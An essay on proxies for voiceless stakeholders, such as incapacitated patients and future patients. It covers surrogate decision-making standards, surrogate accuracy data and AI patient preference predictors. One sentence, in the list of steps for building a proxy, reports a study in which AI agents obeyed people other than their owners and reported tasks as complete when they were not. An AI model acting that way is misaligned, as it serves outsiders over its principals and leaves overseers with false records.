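# Voiceless stakeholders in AI decision-making: proxies for future and incapacitated people, and how proxies are captured

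## Who cannot object, and what a proxy does

A voiceless stakeholder is someone whose interests a decision affects but who cannot take part in it or object to it. Examples include an unconscious patient and a person who will fall ill ten years from now and be subject to rules that a hospital adopts today. The usual remedy is to use a proxy, which is a person, office or AI system that speaks or decides for a voiceless stakeholder. The represented party is the person or class for whom the proxy speaks. In medicine, a human proxy who makes decisions for an incapacitated patient is called a surrogate.

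AI systems can help make such decisions, for example by ranking the patients or recommending the policy. They can also help represent an absent person, by estimating what that person would want or speaking for them in a meeting.

### A hospital committee

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system to rank patients for intensive care whenever it has more patients than beds. A committee of doctors and managers approves any change to the system, and one member of the committee speaks for future patients. The system has ranked an unconscious patient low on today's list, and the patient's sister acts as surrogate.

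The managers now propose to drop the yearly check in which staff compare the system's rankings with how patients fared. This would free staff time at once and leave today's rankings unchanged. But the rankings will become less accurate as treatments and patients change, and this will harm people who are not yet patients.

A faithful proxy objects when it sees that a proposal harms the party it represents, so a faithful member for future patients would object here unless they had not understood the proposal. A captured proxy holds the office but serves another party's interest where that interest conflicts with the represented party's. For example, a member might vote as the managers want because the managers decide whether to renew the member's appointment. The managers, whose interest the member then serves, are the capturing party. A member who agrees with the managers about harmless changes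 is not captured, because no interests conflict.

A proxy is absent when the seat is vacant or its holder takes no part. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, points to Israel's parliamentary commissioner for future generations and a similar French council. Nobody refilled the posts, but both offices continued to exist on paper because their founding documents remained valid. Rose does not count an unstaffed office as a proxy.

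To find out which kind of proxy the hospital has, an outsider must usually start with the log of proposals, objections, votes and outcomes. The log may contain no objections whether the member is captured or the chair is empty.

### Three ways to lack a voice

People who were once able to decide leave the most evidence of what they would want. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out the order in which surrogates should use it. The surrogate should first follow wishes the patient actually expressed, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which a competent person gives instructions for later treatment. If there are none, the surrogate should infer a presumed wish from the patient's values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. Both steps apply substituted judgment, the standard of choosing what the patient would have chosen. Only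 when there is too little evidence for either step should the surrogate turn to best interests, the standard of choosing what is best for the patient overall. Some of these patients will recover, for instance from a delirium or a stroke, and can then tell the surrogate that the choice was wrong.

People who have never been able to decide for themselves have made no earlier choices that could guide a proxy. Carers may know what calms or distresses them, which is evidence about their welfare but little evidence of what they would choose if they could. Funer and Hempeler therefore apply the best-interests standard to them from the start.

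With people who do not yet exist, even the individual is missing. They can neither appoint a representative nor dismiss one, and Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, adds that they cannot criticise what others say in their name, which is how living people correct a bad spokesman between elections. Their interests will also differ from one another. In Iñigo González-Ricoy's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher relays a worry of Anja Karnein's: a representative may find it convenient to push a private agenda under cover of people who cannot contradict it. (Today's decisions also affect who will be born, which raises a separate puzzle, the non-identity problem.)

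Most of the people who will need intensive care at the hospital next year are alive now and able to answer a questionnaire, but nobody knows which residents they are. A survey of the district therefore gives some evidence about future patients as a group. If a rule stays in force for thirty years, the survey becomes less and less informative about the patients the rule affects.

Incapacity is common. Funer and Hempeler estimate that roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when key decisions must be made, as do around 40–45% of psychiatric inpatients. An older paper, *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015), found similar rates of 34% among medical patients and 45% among psychiatric patients, though it combined inpatients with outpatients and covered very different groups.

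A smaller study, *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (2009), describes these patients in more detail. It found that 52 of 195 patients on acute medical wards (26.7%) could not consent. Of those, 38 were unconscious, unable to communicate or too impaired to give their own name or date of birth. A psychiatric assessment identified the other 14.

Cases like those 14 are the worrying ones, because somebody has to notice incapacity before anybody looks for a surrogate. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (2026) cites figures that 26% of medical inpatients lack capacity and that clinicians recognise this in only 42% of them. If both figures hold for the same wards, about 15 in every 100 inpatients lack capacity without their doctors knowing it. Such a patient may well have no proxy and a signed consent form that gives no sign of the incapacity.

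### Silence is not consent

None of these people will object to dropping the yearly check, and a busy committee could easily mistake their silence for agreement. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, lists other reasons for low resistance: people may have no way out, objecting may demand too much of them, the system may dampen the consequences, or the analyst may be measuring something the conflict does not affect. Under Farzulla's rule, parties who are harmed later keep their full stake in the decision, even if they are silent when resistance is measured.

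A little arithmetic makes the danger plain. Farzulla defines the consenting share of a decision as

q = (stakes of those who consent) ÷ (stakes of everyone affected).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff and present patients hold 4 units of stake in the yearly check and all agree to drop it, while future patients hold 6 units and say nothing. The consenting share of stake, q, is 1 (unanimity) if silence counts as consent, but 0.4, short of a simple majority, if it counts as refusal. The result depends on how the analyst codes people who could not have answered. Farzulla advises reporting both bounds and distinguishing "no recorded objection" from "a recorded act of consent".

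A yes from the member for future patients doesn't move those 6 units across either. A proxy has delegated authority only to the extent that the people it represents granted it, and future patients have granted none. Their proxy can argue for them but can't consent for them in the sense that a competent patient consents to surgery.

Four questions need separate answers, then, and people often let one answer stand in for the rest.

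If the ranking takes effect unless a doctor overrides it within ten minutes, whoever designed that default shares control of the decision with the committee that formally holds it. Doctors have little control if they don't have time to use their veto.

The hospital's board may have authorised the committee to act as a proxy, and the unconscious patient may once have named her sister as surrogate. Both authorisations have limits. The sister's covers the patient's own treatment, but not the rule the system uses to rank everyone.

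Farzulla uses "alignment" to describe whose interests a controller serves, and measures it as the correlation between what the controller pursues and what the affected person would pursue, over a stated range of situations. Alignment neither requires authorisation nor follows from it. A kindly committee may serve future patients well although they never appointed it, and a properly appointed surrogate may choose badly.

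How much resistance does it meet? Resistance is the easiest of the four to count, but the least informative when the people affected are voiceless. Farzulla also proposed a formula that combines stakes, alignment and missing information into a single "friction" score. In his own exploratory tests, the score alone failed to predict how well simulated agents coordinated, but the four questions do not depend on it.

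### Does being affected earn a say?

Most arguments that a hospital owes absent people a seat start from the all-affected principle. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea back to Roman law and widens it to include companies and charities, so that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Rose uses the principle to justify proxies for people not yet born, as do Lawrence and Reder (2025) in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*.

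Critics dispute the step from being affected by a decision to being entitled to take part in it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, gives the example of a job appointment. The candidates have more at stake than anyone, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee give their interests due consideration. Miller thinks affected people are generally entitled to such consideration, less often to be consulted, and still less often to a place in the deciding body. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, examine three reasons that others have given for the step (protecting interests, self-government and welfare), add two of their own (equal relations and fairness), and conclude that all five fail.

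Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that only someone able to act politically can have a right to participate, and the unborn cannot act politically. On this view, appointing a spokesman for them might lead to morally better decisions, but it is neither a form of participation nor a matter of right. *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* similarly accepts that future generations might be included through proxies, but denies that democratic legitimacy strictly requires this.

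Defenders of the all-affected principle answer that a claim to inclusion need not be a claim to a vote. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that the claim grows with the threat to a person's essential interests, meaning self-development and self-determination, so trivial effects create almost no claim. Institutions can meet the claim in many ways, including legal standing and representation by advocates. Fung and Gray count even a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on others as a passive form of influence. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire" that should prompt an investigation when a decision damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. Farzulla (2026), in *Stakes Without Voice*, concedes that Miller's objection is serious but points out that the gap between stakes and voice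 remains whether the duty is called participation or protection.

This reply seems good enough for voiceless stakeholders. They could not use a right to participate if they had one, so the dispute over that right matters little to them. They can still receive due consideration, but a committee that alone judges whether it has considered them properly has little incentive to check carefully, and a proxy is one way to make sure somebody does.

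Miller's objection does apply to the question of what powers a proxy should have. The unconscious patient is competing with others for a bed, so giving her sister a vote on today's ranking would be like putting a candidate on the selection committee. Her sister should have a hearing and an honest answer instead. The case for a vote is stronger for the member who represents future patients, because those patients will all live under the rule and mostly share an interest in accurate rankings, though the all-affected principle doesn't settle whether that member should have one.

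### From affected people to a working proxy

Representation by proxy takes five steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. **Identify who is affected.** Farzulla would have the hospital do this in advance, by asking who is exposed to the consequences. The list should cover those who stand to lose under any of the options, since the choice itself settles whom it harms. *What can go wrong:* a hospital that works from complaints will leave out everyone who cannot complain.

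2. **Choose a standard.** For the unconscious patient it is substituted judgment as far as the evidence reaches, and best interests after that. Future patients leave only an estimate of what is good for them as a class. *What can go wrong:* a conscientious proxy with the wrong standard will answer the wrong question, such as what most people would want when this patient wanted something else.

3. **Appoint the proxy.** Somebody has to select a person from a qualified pool under stated rules, and the decision-makers have to recognise the result. *What can go wrong:* the appointing body may choose someone who depends on it, or choose nobody.

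4. **Give it information and powers.** The member for future patients needs the proposal and the test results before the vote, and some means of making the committee respond, such as a right to written reasons. *What can go wrong:* a proxy who learns of the change afterwards, or whom the committee may ignore, protects no one.

5. **Record what it does.** The log should hold the proposals, objections and votes, and what happened to patients later. *What can go wrong:* the log may be false, a live risk with AI proxies, given that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed AI agents obeying people other than their owners and reporting tasks as complete when they were not.

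The represented party can still lose even when all five steps go well. Setälä separates misrepresentation, where someone gets future people's interests wrong through ignorance, bias or intent, from negligence, where decision-makers fail to give those interests proper weight. Better deliberation helps with misrepresentation but may do much less about negligence, because a committee can hear an accurate account of what future patients stand to lose, agree with it, and still drop the yearly check. Rose's survey of 25 public bodies that speak for future generations in democracies suggests that this weakness is common, since most have the means to voice those interests but many can do little when a government ignores them.

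## Human surrogates for incapacitated patients

A surrogate usually has more power than a spokesman for future generations, because doctors will often start or stop a treatment when a surrogate asks them to. The surrogate's difficulty is working out what to ask for.

### Three standards at one bedside

When a severe stroke leaves a patient unconscious, doctors may ask her sister whether to put her on a ventilator. A surrogate should follow the patient's expressed wishes if there are any. If there are none, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate should rely on the patient's best interests only when there is too little evidence to judge what she would have chosen.

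If the patient signed an advance directive refusing ventilation "if I am unlikely to recognise my family again", her sister should follow it. The sister still has to interpret it, because the doctors put the patient's chance of recognising her family again at 40% and the patient never explained what she meant by "unlikely". Funer and Hempeler note that directives are often too vague for the decision at hand, or don't fit it, and that many people never write one.

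A directive is better evidence of what a patient would choose than a relative's guess. Funer and Hempeler give another reason to put it first, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that signing a directive is itself an act of choice. A will works in much the same way, because it disposes of the estate even if the whole family is sure that the dead man would have changed his mind.

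If a stroke patient has left no directive, the sister acting as her surrogate has to work out what she would choose. The sister remembers that the patient nursed their mother through a long illness and said afterward that she never wanted to live like that. But "like that" could have meant the pain, the nursing home or the dependence on others, and the stroke may not lead to all of these. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on whether similar reasoning could extend to children, divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question (what would this patient choose now, if able to?) and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to act on the answer.

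Some surrogates reject the idea that they should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that estimate a patient's choice. Twenty-one supported the idea, but the other five saw no use for such a tool because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view in the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

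If the sisters had not spoken for twenty years, the best-interests standard might be the only one left. The surrogate would then ask what a reasonable person would prefer in the patient's circumstances, weighing the 40% chance of recovery against weeks of discomfort and the risk of severe disability.

The standards can conflict. If the patient always put others first, and her sister is certain she would have wanted a younger patient to have the bed, substituted judgment supports refusing the ventilator, while best interests may well support accepting it. The managers, who are short of beds, would also welcome a refusal, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether the sister is serving the patient or the managers.

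### The contented patient who once refused treatment

Putting earlier wishes first assumes that they keep their authority after the person has changed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended that assumption in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described in a medical journal. Margo had lost much of her memory but seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If she now caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure it, but the directive would rule them out.

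Dworkin thinks that respect for Margo's autonomy requires doctors to follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests in how life feels, such as comfort and pleasure, from critical interests in whether one's life goes well by one's own considered judgment. Critical interests may include raising children well, finishing a piece of work or dying in a way that fits the life before it. Margo still has pleasures, but Dworkin argues that she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. Her earlier view therefore remains her only one, and it also covers the years of dementia.

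He also reaches this result by appealing to autonomy. On his account, we respect people's choices, even foolish ones, because choosing lets them shape a life according to their own character. Once someone loses that ability, their new choices no longer have this claim to respect, but their earlier choices still do. He calls this precedent autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much about the shape of a whole life as Dworkin supposes, since many take life a day at a time. People who sign directives may also know little about what dementia is like, and Margo, unlike a competent patient, can't change her instruction if dementia turns out to be less dreadful than she expected. Dresser also raises a problem of personal identity. If dementia has broken enough of the psychological links between Margo and the woman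 who signed the directive, it is unclear why the directive should bind Margo. Dresser thinks doctors and the law should give priority to the patient in front of them, who would lose real enjoyment if the directive were followed.

The main question is whether a person can still have an interest in how her life goes after she loses any ability to care about it. People honour the wishes of the dead, which suggests that she can. But carrying out a dead woman's wishes seldom takes away anything she could still enjoy, whereas Margo would lose the rest of a pleasant life. Dresser's point about information seems easier to deal with. If Margo had visited a dementia ward before signing and added "even if I seem happy", only the disagreement over whether her earlier interests survive would remain.

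Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with dementia can't survey their whole lives but can still value things, which means thinking them worth caring about as well as wanting them. A surrogate should help such a patient live by those values, so the patient's present attitudes are worth investigating before anyone relies on an old document. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues similarly advise asking incapacitated patients about their current attitudes, as far as they can express them, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The answers may indicate what the patient used to want, and may also deserve weight in their own right.

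The stroke patient is unconscious and has no present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones, so the dispute doesn't affect today's decision about the ventilator. It would matter if she woke with lasting brain damage and seemed content, but had a directive refusing antibiotics. If her sister then agreed to antibiotics, an auditor might record that she ignored the patient's instructions, when she might have agreed with Dresser that the patient's present interests should take priority over the directive.

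### Supporting a decision instead of replacing it

Dworkin and Dresser assume that someone else will decide for Margo. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) has led many disability advocates to question that assumption. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity, the power to make decisions that the law recognises, on an equal basis with everyone else. It also obliges states to provide the support disabled people need to use that power. In its first General Comment (2014), the committee that monitors the convention told states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which the person decides and a supporter explains the options, allows time, and helps the person communicate.

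Most adults may legally refuse good medical advice for bad reasons without first passing a test of their reasoning. One argument against surrogates is that requiring people with dementia or a learning disability to pass such a test, and giving their decisions to someone else if they fail, treats them worse because of a disability. On this view, people who find it hard to decide should get help with deciding, just as people who can't climb stairs should get a ramp.

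Incapacity in hospital patients is often brief. Hirschel and Smetanka (2022) point out that hospitals tend to assess capacity soon after admission, when the patient may be at their worst. Infections, medication and dehydration can all temporarily impair thinking. If a hospital treats the infection, finds the patient's hearing aid and reassesses capacity later, it may not need a surrogate.

The main objection is that some people, such as unconscious patients, have no decision to support. The UN committee replies that when serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of that person's will and preferences instead of on best interests. This comes close to substituted judgment, and someone other than the patient still does the interpreting. Freeman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*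 that a complete ban on substitute decisions could damage the rights to health, liberty and life of people with mental disabilities.

The objection holds for the stroke patient, who needs a surrogate whatever the law calls the role. It is much weaker for the many patients who can express something. But support carries the danger that a supporter will quietly steer a confused patient. Only the patient's signature would appear on the form, so an outsider would have more trouble spotting the influence than if a surrogate had signed in their own name.

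### How accurately surrogates predict patients' choices

Under substituted judgment, surrogates predict what the patient would want. Researchers can't check those predictions by asking an unconscious patient. Earp and colleagues explain that researchers can't always ask afterwards either, because some patients die, and those who recover may answer differently from how they would have answered before the illness.

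Researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes by using hypothetical illnesses and patients who are still competent. The patient says which treatments they would want, and the surrogate separately guesses the patient's answers. The standard historical baseline is a 2006 systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, which covered 16 studies with 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers about 151 scenarios. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that more than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life. In one scenario, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke and can't breathe without a machine.

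Surrogates guessed patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Those whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

Later work has produced broadly similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collected studies in which patients imagined having dementia or another cognitive impairment. Median agreement between surrogates and patients was 71%, with half the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%. Some of these studies date from the 1990s, so the evidence is not all new. In one of them, a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates were right 63% of the time overall, but their accuracy ranged from 17% in one scenario to 97% in another.

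#### What 76.5% can mean

The simplest measure of a surrogate's accuracy is raw agreement, the share of the surrogate's answers that match the patient's. When most patients want the same thing, this measure overstates how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because a stranger could score well by always naming the most popular choice.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

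*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* put four decisions about acute stroke to 200 pairs. Raw agreement was 76.5%, but kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was never higher than 0.18 and was slightly below zero in one scenario.

In the first scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and patients and surrogates agreed 96% of the time. Because 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and surrogates predicted that choice for 97.5% of them, they would have agreed by chance in 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1% of pairs. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

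The study's counts also allow a blunter comparison, with a rule that names the commonest choice for every patient.

| Decision | Surrogates correct | Commonest choice correct | Patients with the rarer wish whose surrogates guessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

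The rule beats the surrogates in all three. More worryingly, the surrogates guessed correctly for only 12 of the 67 patients with the rarer wish. Such patients most need someone who knows them, because a sensible hospital default would serve patients with ordinary wishes reasonably well.

When nearly all patients want the same treatment, a handful of patients can change kappa substantially. If surrogates had identified one more of the five patients who refused the drug, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to about 0.35. Neither measure distinguishes wrongly accepting a treatment from wrongly refusing it. A surrogate who wrongly accepts a ventilator can often ask doctors to withdraw it later, but one who wrongly refuses it may not be able to reverse the decision.

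#### Does talking about it help?

Discussing end-of-life care beforehand may not make surrogates more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review, with the same 68% result, in which earlier discussion made no significant difference. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know".

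Two older studies in the dementia collection are more encouraging. In one study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were 29% more accurate on average. In the 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a member of the research team. The first result could be because the families who had discussed preferences already knew each other well, but the second suggests that a well-run conversation can help.

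The mixed results may be partly because families talk in generalities. *Evaluation of a Tablet-Based Emotion Regulation Intervention for Surrogate Decision-Makers* enrolled 48 surrogates of critically ill patients. Just over half had discussed end-of-life care with the patient, but 30 of the 48 had never discussed mechanical ventilation and 40 had never discussed artificial feeding. Many of their conversations were probably like the stroke patient's remark about not wanting to live "like that."

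Such talks may still make surrogates more confident. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates drew confidence from earlier discussions with their partners. However, *Prediction of life-story narrative* describes a study of African-American dialysis patients in which patients and surrogates agreed on goals for end-of-life care in only 35% of cases, and agreement had little to do with the surrogates' confidence.

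#### Why an imaginary illness may mislead

A healthy person imagining a ventilator may firmly refuse it, but no longer be sure when they would otherwise die that day. People also get used to disabilities they once thought unbearable. A patient's questionnaire answer is therefore an uncertain standard for judging surrogates, and a surrogate whose prediction differs from it may sometimes be closer to what the patient would have wanted.

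Surrogates also behave differently in real cases. Of the 48 surrogates in the tablet trial, 30 had moderate to severe anxiety. Volunteers filling in a form don't have that strain, but they also don't have days of talks with doctors or a chance to watch how the patient responds to treatment. Anxiety may lower accuracy and the extra information may raise it, so 68% might be too high or too low for real cases. The form of the question also affects accuracy. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a review in which surrogates were more accurate when they had to choose an answer and when the scenario was more extreme.

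Earp and colleagues suggest that researchers could improve the test by asking people close to losing capacity what they would want, then comparing the answers with predictions made only from earlier information. If the patient recovers, researchers could ask again. This would bring the test closer to a real decision, although it still couldn't establish what the patient wanted while unconscious.

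### Surrogates' own values

Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues examined one likely source of error in an October 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They gave nearly 6,000 respondents short descriptions of an unconscious 85-year-old who was in hospital with a sudden, severe illness and had depended on others before admission. Each respondent judged one patient with dementia and one without. The researchers randomly varied other details, including whether the patient had an advance directive, the surrogate's relationship to the patient, and the treatment at issue.

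Respondents endorsed life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases when the patient had normal cognition and in 21.5% when the patient had dementia (*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients*, *Psychiatric News*, 2026). Some of that gap could reflect accurate prediction of patients' wishes, since many people would want less treatment if they had dementia. But dementia also reduced support by 18.6 percentage points when the patient had a directive requesting treatment. Respondents may have thought the directive was out of date. Even so, neither Dworkin's view nor Dresser's does much to justify withholding requested treatment simply because the patient now has dementia.

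Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it for the patient. An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues' *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, found that respondents tended to choose what they would want themselves when the patient's wishes were unclear. They also ignored requests for treatment more often when the patient had dementia, and chose unwanted treatment for patients without it.

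Projecting one's own values onto a patient is sometimes reasonable. If the sister knows nothing about the patient's wishes, her own are at least some evidence, because the two women grew up in the same house. The 2026 study therefore suggests that people choose a surrogate who shares their values. The sister's values are poor evidence when they differ from the patient's, and she may not realise that they do.

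The experiment is a limited guide to how real surrogates decide. Its descriptions left out the patient's chance of survival, the severity of the dementia and the quality of life before admission, all of which a real surrogate would ask about. Respondents had to assume these details, and people with different values may have imagined different patients.

### When the surrogate is a stranger

Some patients have no surrogate. The American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) calls them "unrepresented", replacing the older term "unbefriended". A court may appoint a guardian for them. In Michigan, a court may also appoint one for a patient with close family, because state law gives a spouse or adult child no automatic right to make the patient's medical decisions.

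In *Hospital-Initiated Guardianship for Older Adults* (2026), Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues reviewed the cases of 236 patients over 60 whom the University of Michigan's hospital had referred for guardianship between 2019 and 2024. Courts granted 91% of the petitions. Patients had been in the hospital for an average of a month when it filed. About two-thirds of the guardianships began as temporary, and a quarter were permanent from the start.

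Kornicki (2026), in *THE HOSPITAL PIPELINE*, gives the results from the viewpoint of a campaigner against guardianship. Of the 211 patients who lived long enough to receive a guardian, just over half got someone they knew and the rest got a professional. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were much more likely to get a professional. Patients with no education beyond high school were more likely to come under full rather than limited guardianship.

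Nearly all the patients had come to the hospital from their own homes, but only 20% returned there. The rate was about the same for patients with professional guardians, 80% of whom, Kornicki stresses, went somewhere else, such as a nursing home. Patients whose guardians knew them therefore can't have gone home much more often, so these figures aren't evidence against the professionals. The illness that took away a patient's capacity may have made a return home impractical, whoever the guardian was.

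Palliative care relieves pain and other symptoms in seriously ill people. *WHO GETS COMFORT* (Kornicki, 2026) reports that patients with a guardian they knew were much more likely to see the hospital's palliative team than patients with a professional guardian, whatever their insurance. A relative at the bedside may notice distress and ask for help, while a professional with many clients may rarely visit. But the courts did not assign guardians at random. *Court appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* (Michigan Medicine, 2026) describes patients with professional guardians as an especially vulnerable group, so they may have differed in other ways that affected their care.

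Some patients may also not have had a suitable relative available. Adult Protective Services, the state agency that investigates abuse and neglect, had assessed 62 of the 236 patients before they came to the hospital, and another 44 were referred to it during their stay. The researchers did not record what the concern was or who raised it. In some cases the concern may have been about a relative, and in others about a patient living alone without enough food.

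### Honest mistakes and divided loyalties

A surrogate can choose wrongly out of ignorance, by projecting their own values, or by misjudging the risks a patient would take. *A mixed methods investigation* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partners' wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. It attributes some of the errors to different attitudes to risk. The stroke patient and her sister might dread disability equally, yet only one of them would accept the ventilator for a 40% chance of recovery. The sister could then choose wrongly even if she understood the patient's values.

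Other surrogates apply a different standard. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which accuracy improved when researchers told relatives to use substituted judgment, so clearer instructions might prevent some of these mismatches.

None of these surrogates is captured. A captured guardian might, for instance, agree to discharge a patient too early because the hospital that wants the bed back also recommends guardians to the court. An honest mistake could lead to the same decision, but changing who benefits should affect the two cases differently. If the sister refuses the ventilator because she would refuse it for herself, she should still refuse it when the hospital has spare beds, but she might accept it then if her aim was to please the managers.

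The accuracy studies were not designed to detect surrogates who serve someone else's interests. Volunteers gain nothing by guessing a relative's answers one way or the other, so the 68% figure describes people with little reason to be dishonest. Questionnaires about hypothetical strokes cannot show how often surrogates serve someone else when a hospital bed, an inheritance or a guardian's next appointment depends on the decision.

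## AI tools that predict what an incapacitated patient would choose

Relatives who predict a patient's treatment choices are right about two-thirds of the time, and some patients have no relative to ask. Bioethicists have therefore proposed algorithms that could make the prediction or help a surrogate make it. A patient preference predictor (PPP) estimates a patient's treatment choice from the known choices of similar people. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would be a language model adapted to one patient's own writings and records.

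### From a survey to a probability

Annette Rid and David Wendler published a detailed plan for a PPP in 2014, citing evidence that treatment preferences vary with age, gender, religion and other characteristics. Going by Funer and Hempeler's account of the plan, a PPP for the stroke patient would work like this:

1. Researchers survey a large sample of the population. Each person says which treatments they would want in a series of imagined illnesses, and also describes their background, health, values and relevant experiences.
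2. A statistical model finds which of these features go with which choices.
3. When the patient loses capacity, staff enter her features, and the model gives a probability for each option, such as 70% that she would refuse a ventilator and 30% that she would accept one.
4. Her sister weighs the estimate against whatever else she knows.

One way to use a prediction is the "soft" default suggested in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, in which doctors tell the surrogate the prediction and propose to follow it unless she objects. This would help a surrogate who has no idea what the patient wanted. But if a surrogate were too exhausted or intimidated to object, doctors would treat her silence as agreement.

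A patient preference predictor (PPP) can estimate a group's preferences accurately and still be wrong about an individual patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 stroke patients share the same age, religion and education, and that 70 of them would refuse a ventilator. If doctors follow the 70% estimate and withhold the ventilator from all 100, they will go against the wishes of 30. A bigger survey wouldn't help, because the estimate is already correct and age, religion and education don't show which patients are among the 30.

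Now suppose that 20 of the 100 once wrote to a friend that they would want every chance to live.

| | Would accept the ventilator | Would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote to a friend | 18 | 2 |
| Did not write | 12 | 68 |

Doctors who give the ventilator to the letter-writers and withhold it from the others will respect the wishes of 18 + 68 = 86 patients instead of 70. This improvement is the main argument for using personal evidence. However, the 12 patients who would have accepted the ventilator but never wrote a letter still won't receive it.

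### A model of one patient's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A patient preference predictor (PPP) might show that most young women like her would refuse it, even though her own emails might suggest that she would want it.

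To build a P4 for S, developers would first need permission to use her data, ideally from S herself before she fell ill, and otherwise from her surrogate. They would then collect text by or about her, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of talks with her doctor. People could also prepare for a P4 by answering questionnaires about imagined illnesses or playing games that make them trade one good thing for another. If S had done neither, developers could add her relatives' answers about what she would want.

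The developers would use this material to fine-tune a language model, which is a program trained on an enormous general collection of writing to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller collection, so the model's output becomes more like the new material. Developers can give medical records more influence than shopping history by training on the records more times.

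A doctor would then describe S's condition to the P4 and ask whether she would want tube feeding. The P4 would generate an answer and, under the proposal, should also estimate how strongly she would hold that preference and how much she would want her family involved.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes the move from PPPs to P4s as a "race for Px", driven by the hypothesis that more detailed data and newer AI methods will bring predictions closer to what patients want. The hypothesis is plausible, but only testing can confirm it. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype of the P4.

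### What researchers have tested

The most relevant test of a predictor on real people is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It describes three models trained to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a health record, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences.

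All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier published objections to the P4.

Beating partners on the same question is better evidence than matching the 68% average for surrogates, which comes from studies that asked other questions. But as with human surrogates, an accuracy of 70.6% would mean little if nearly that share of participants gave the same answer. The participants also answered only one hypothetical question, which was simpler than the stroke patient's choice of whether to accept weeks of discomfort for a 40% chance of recovery.

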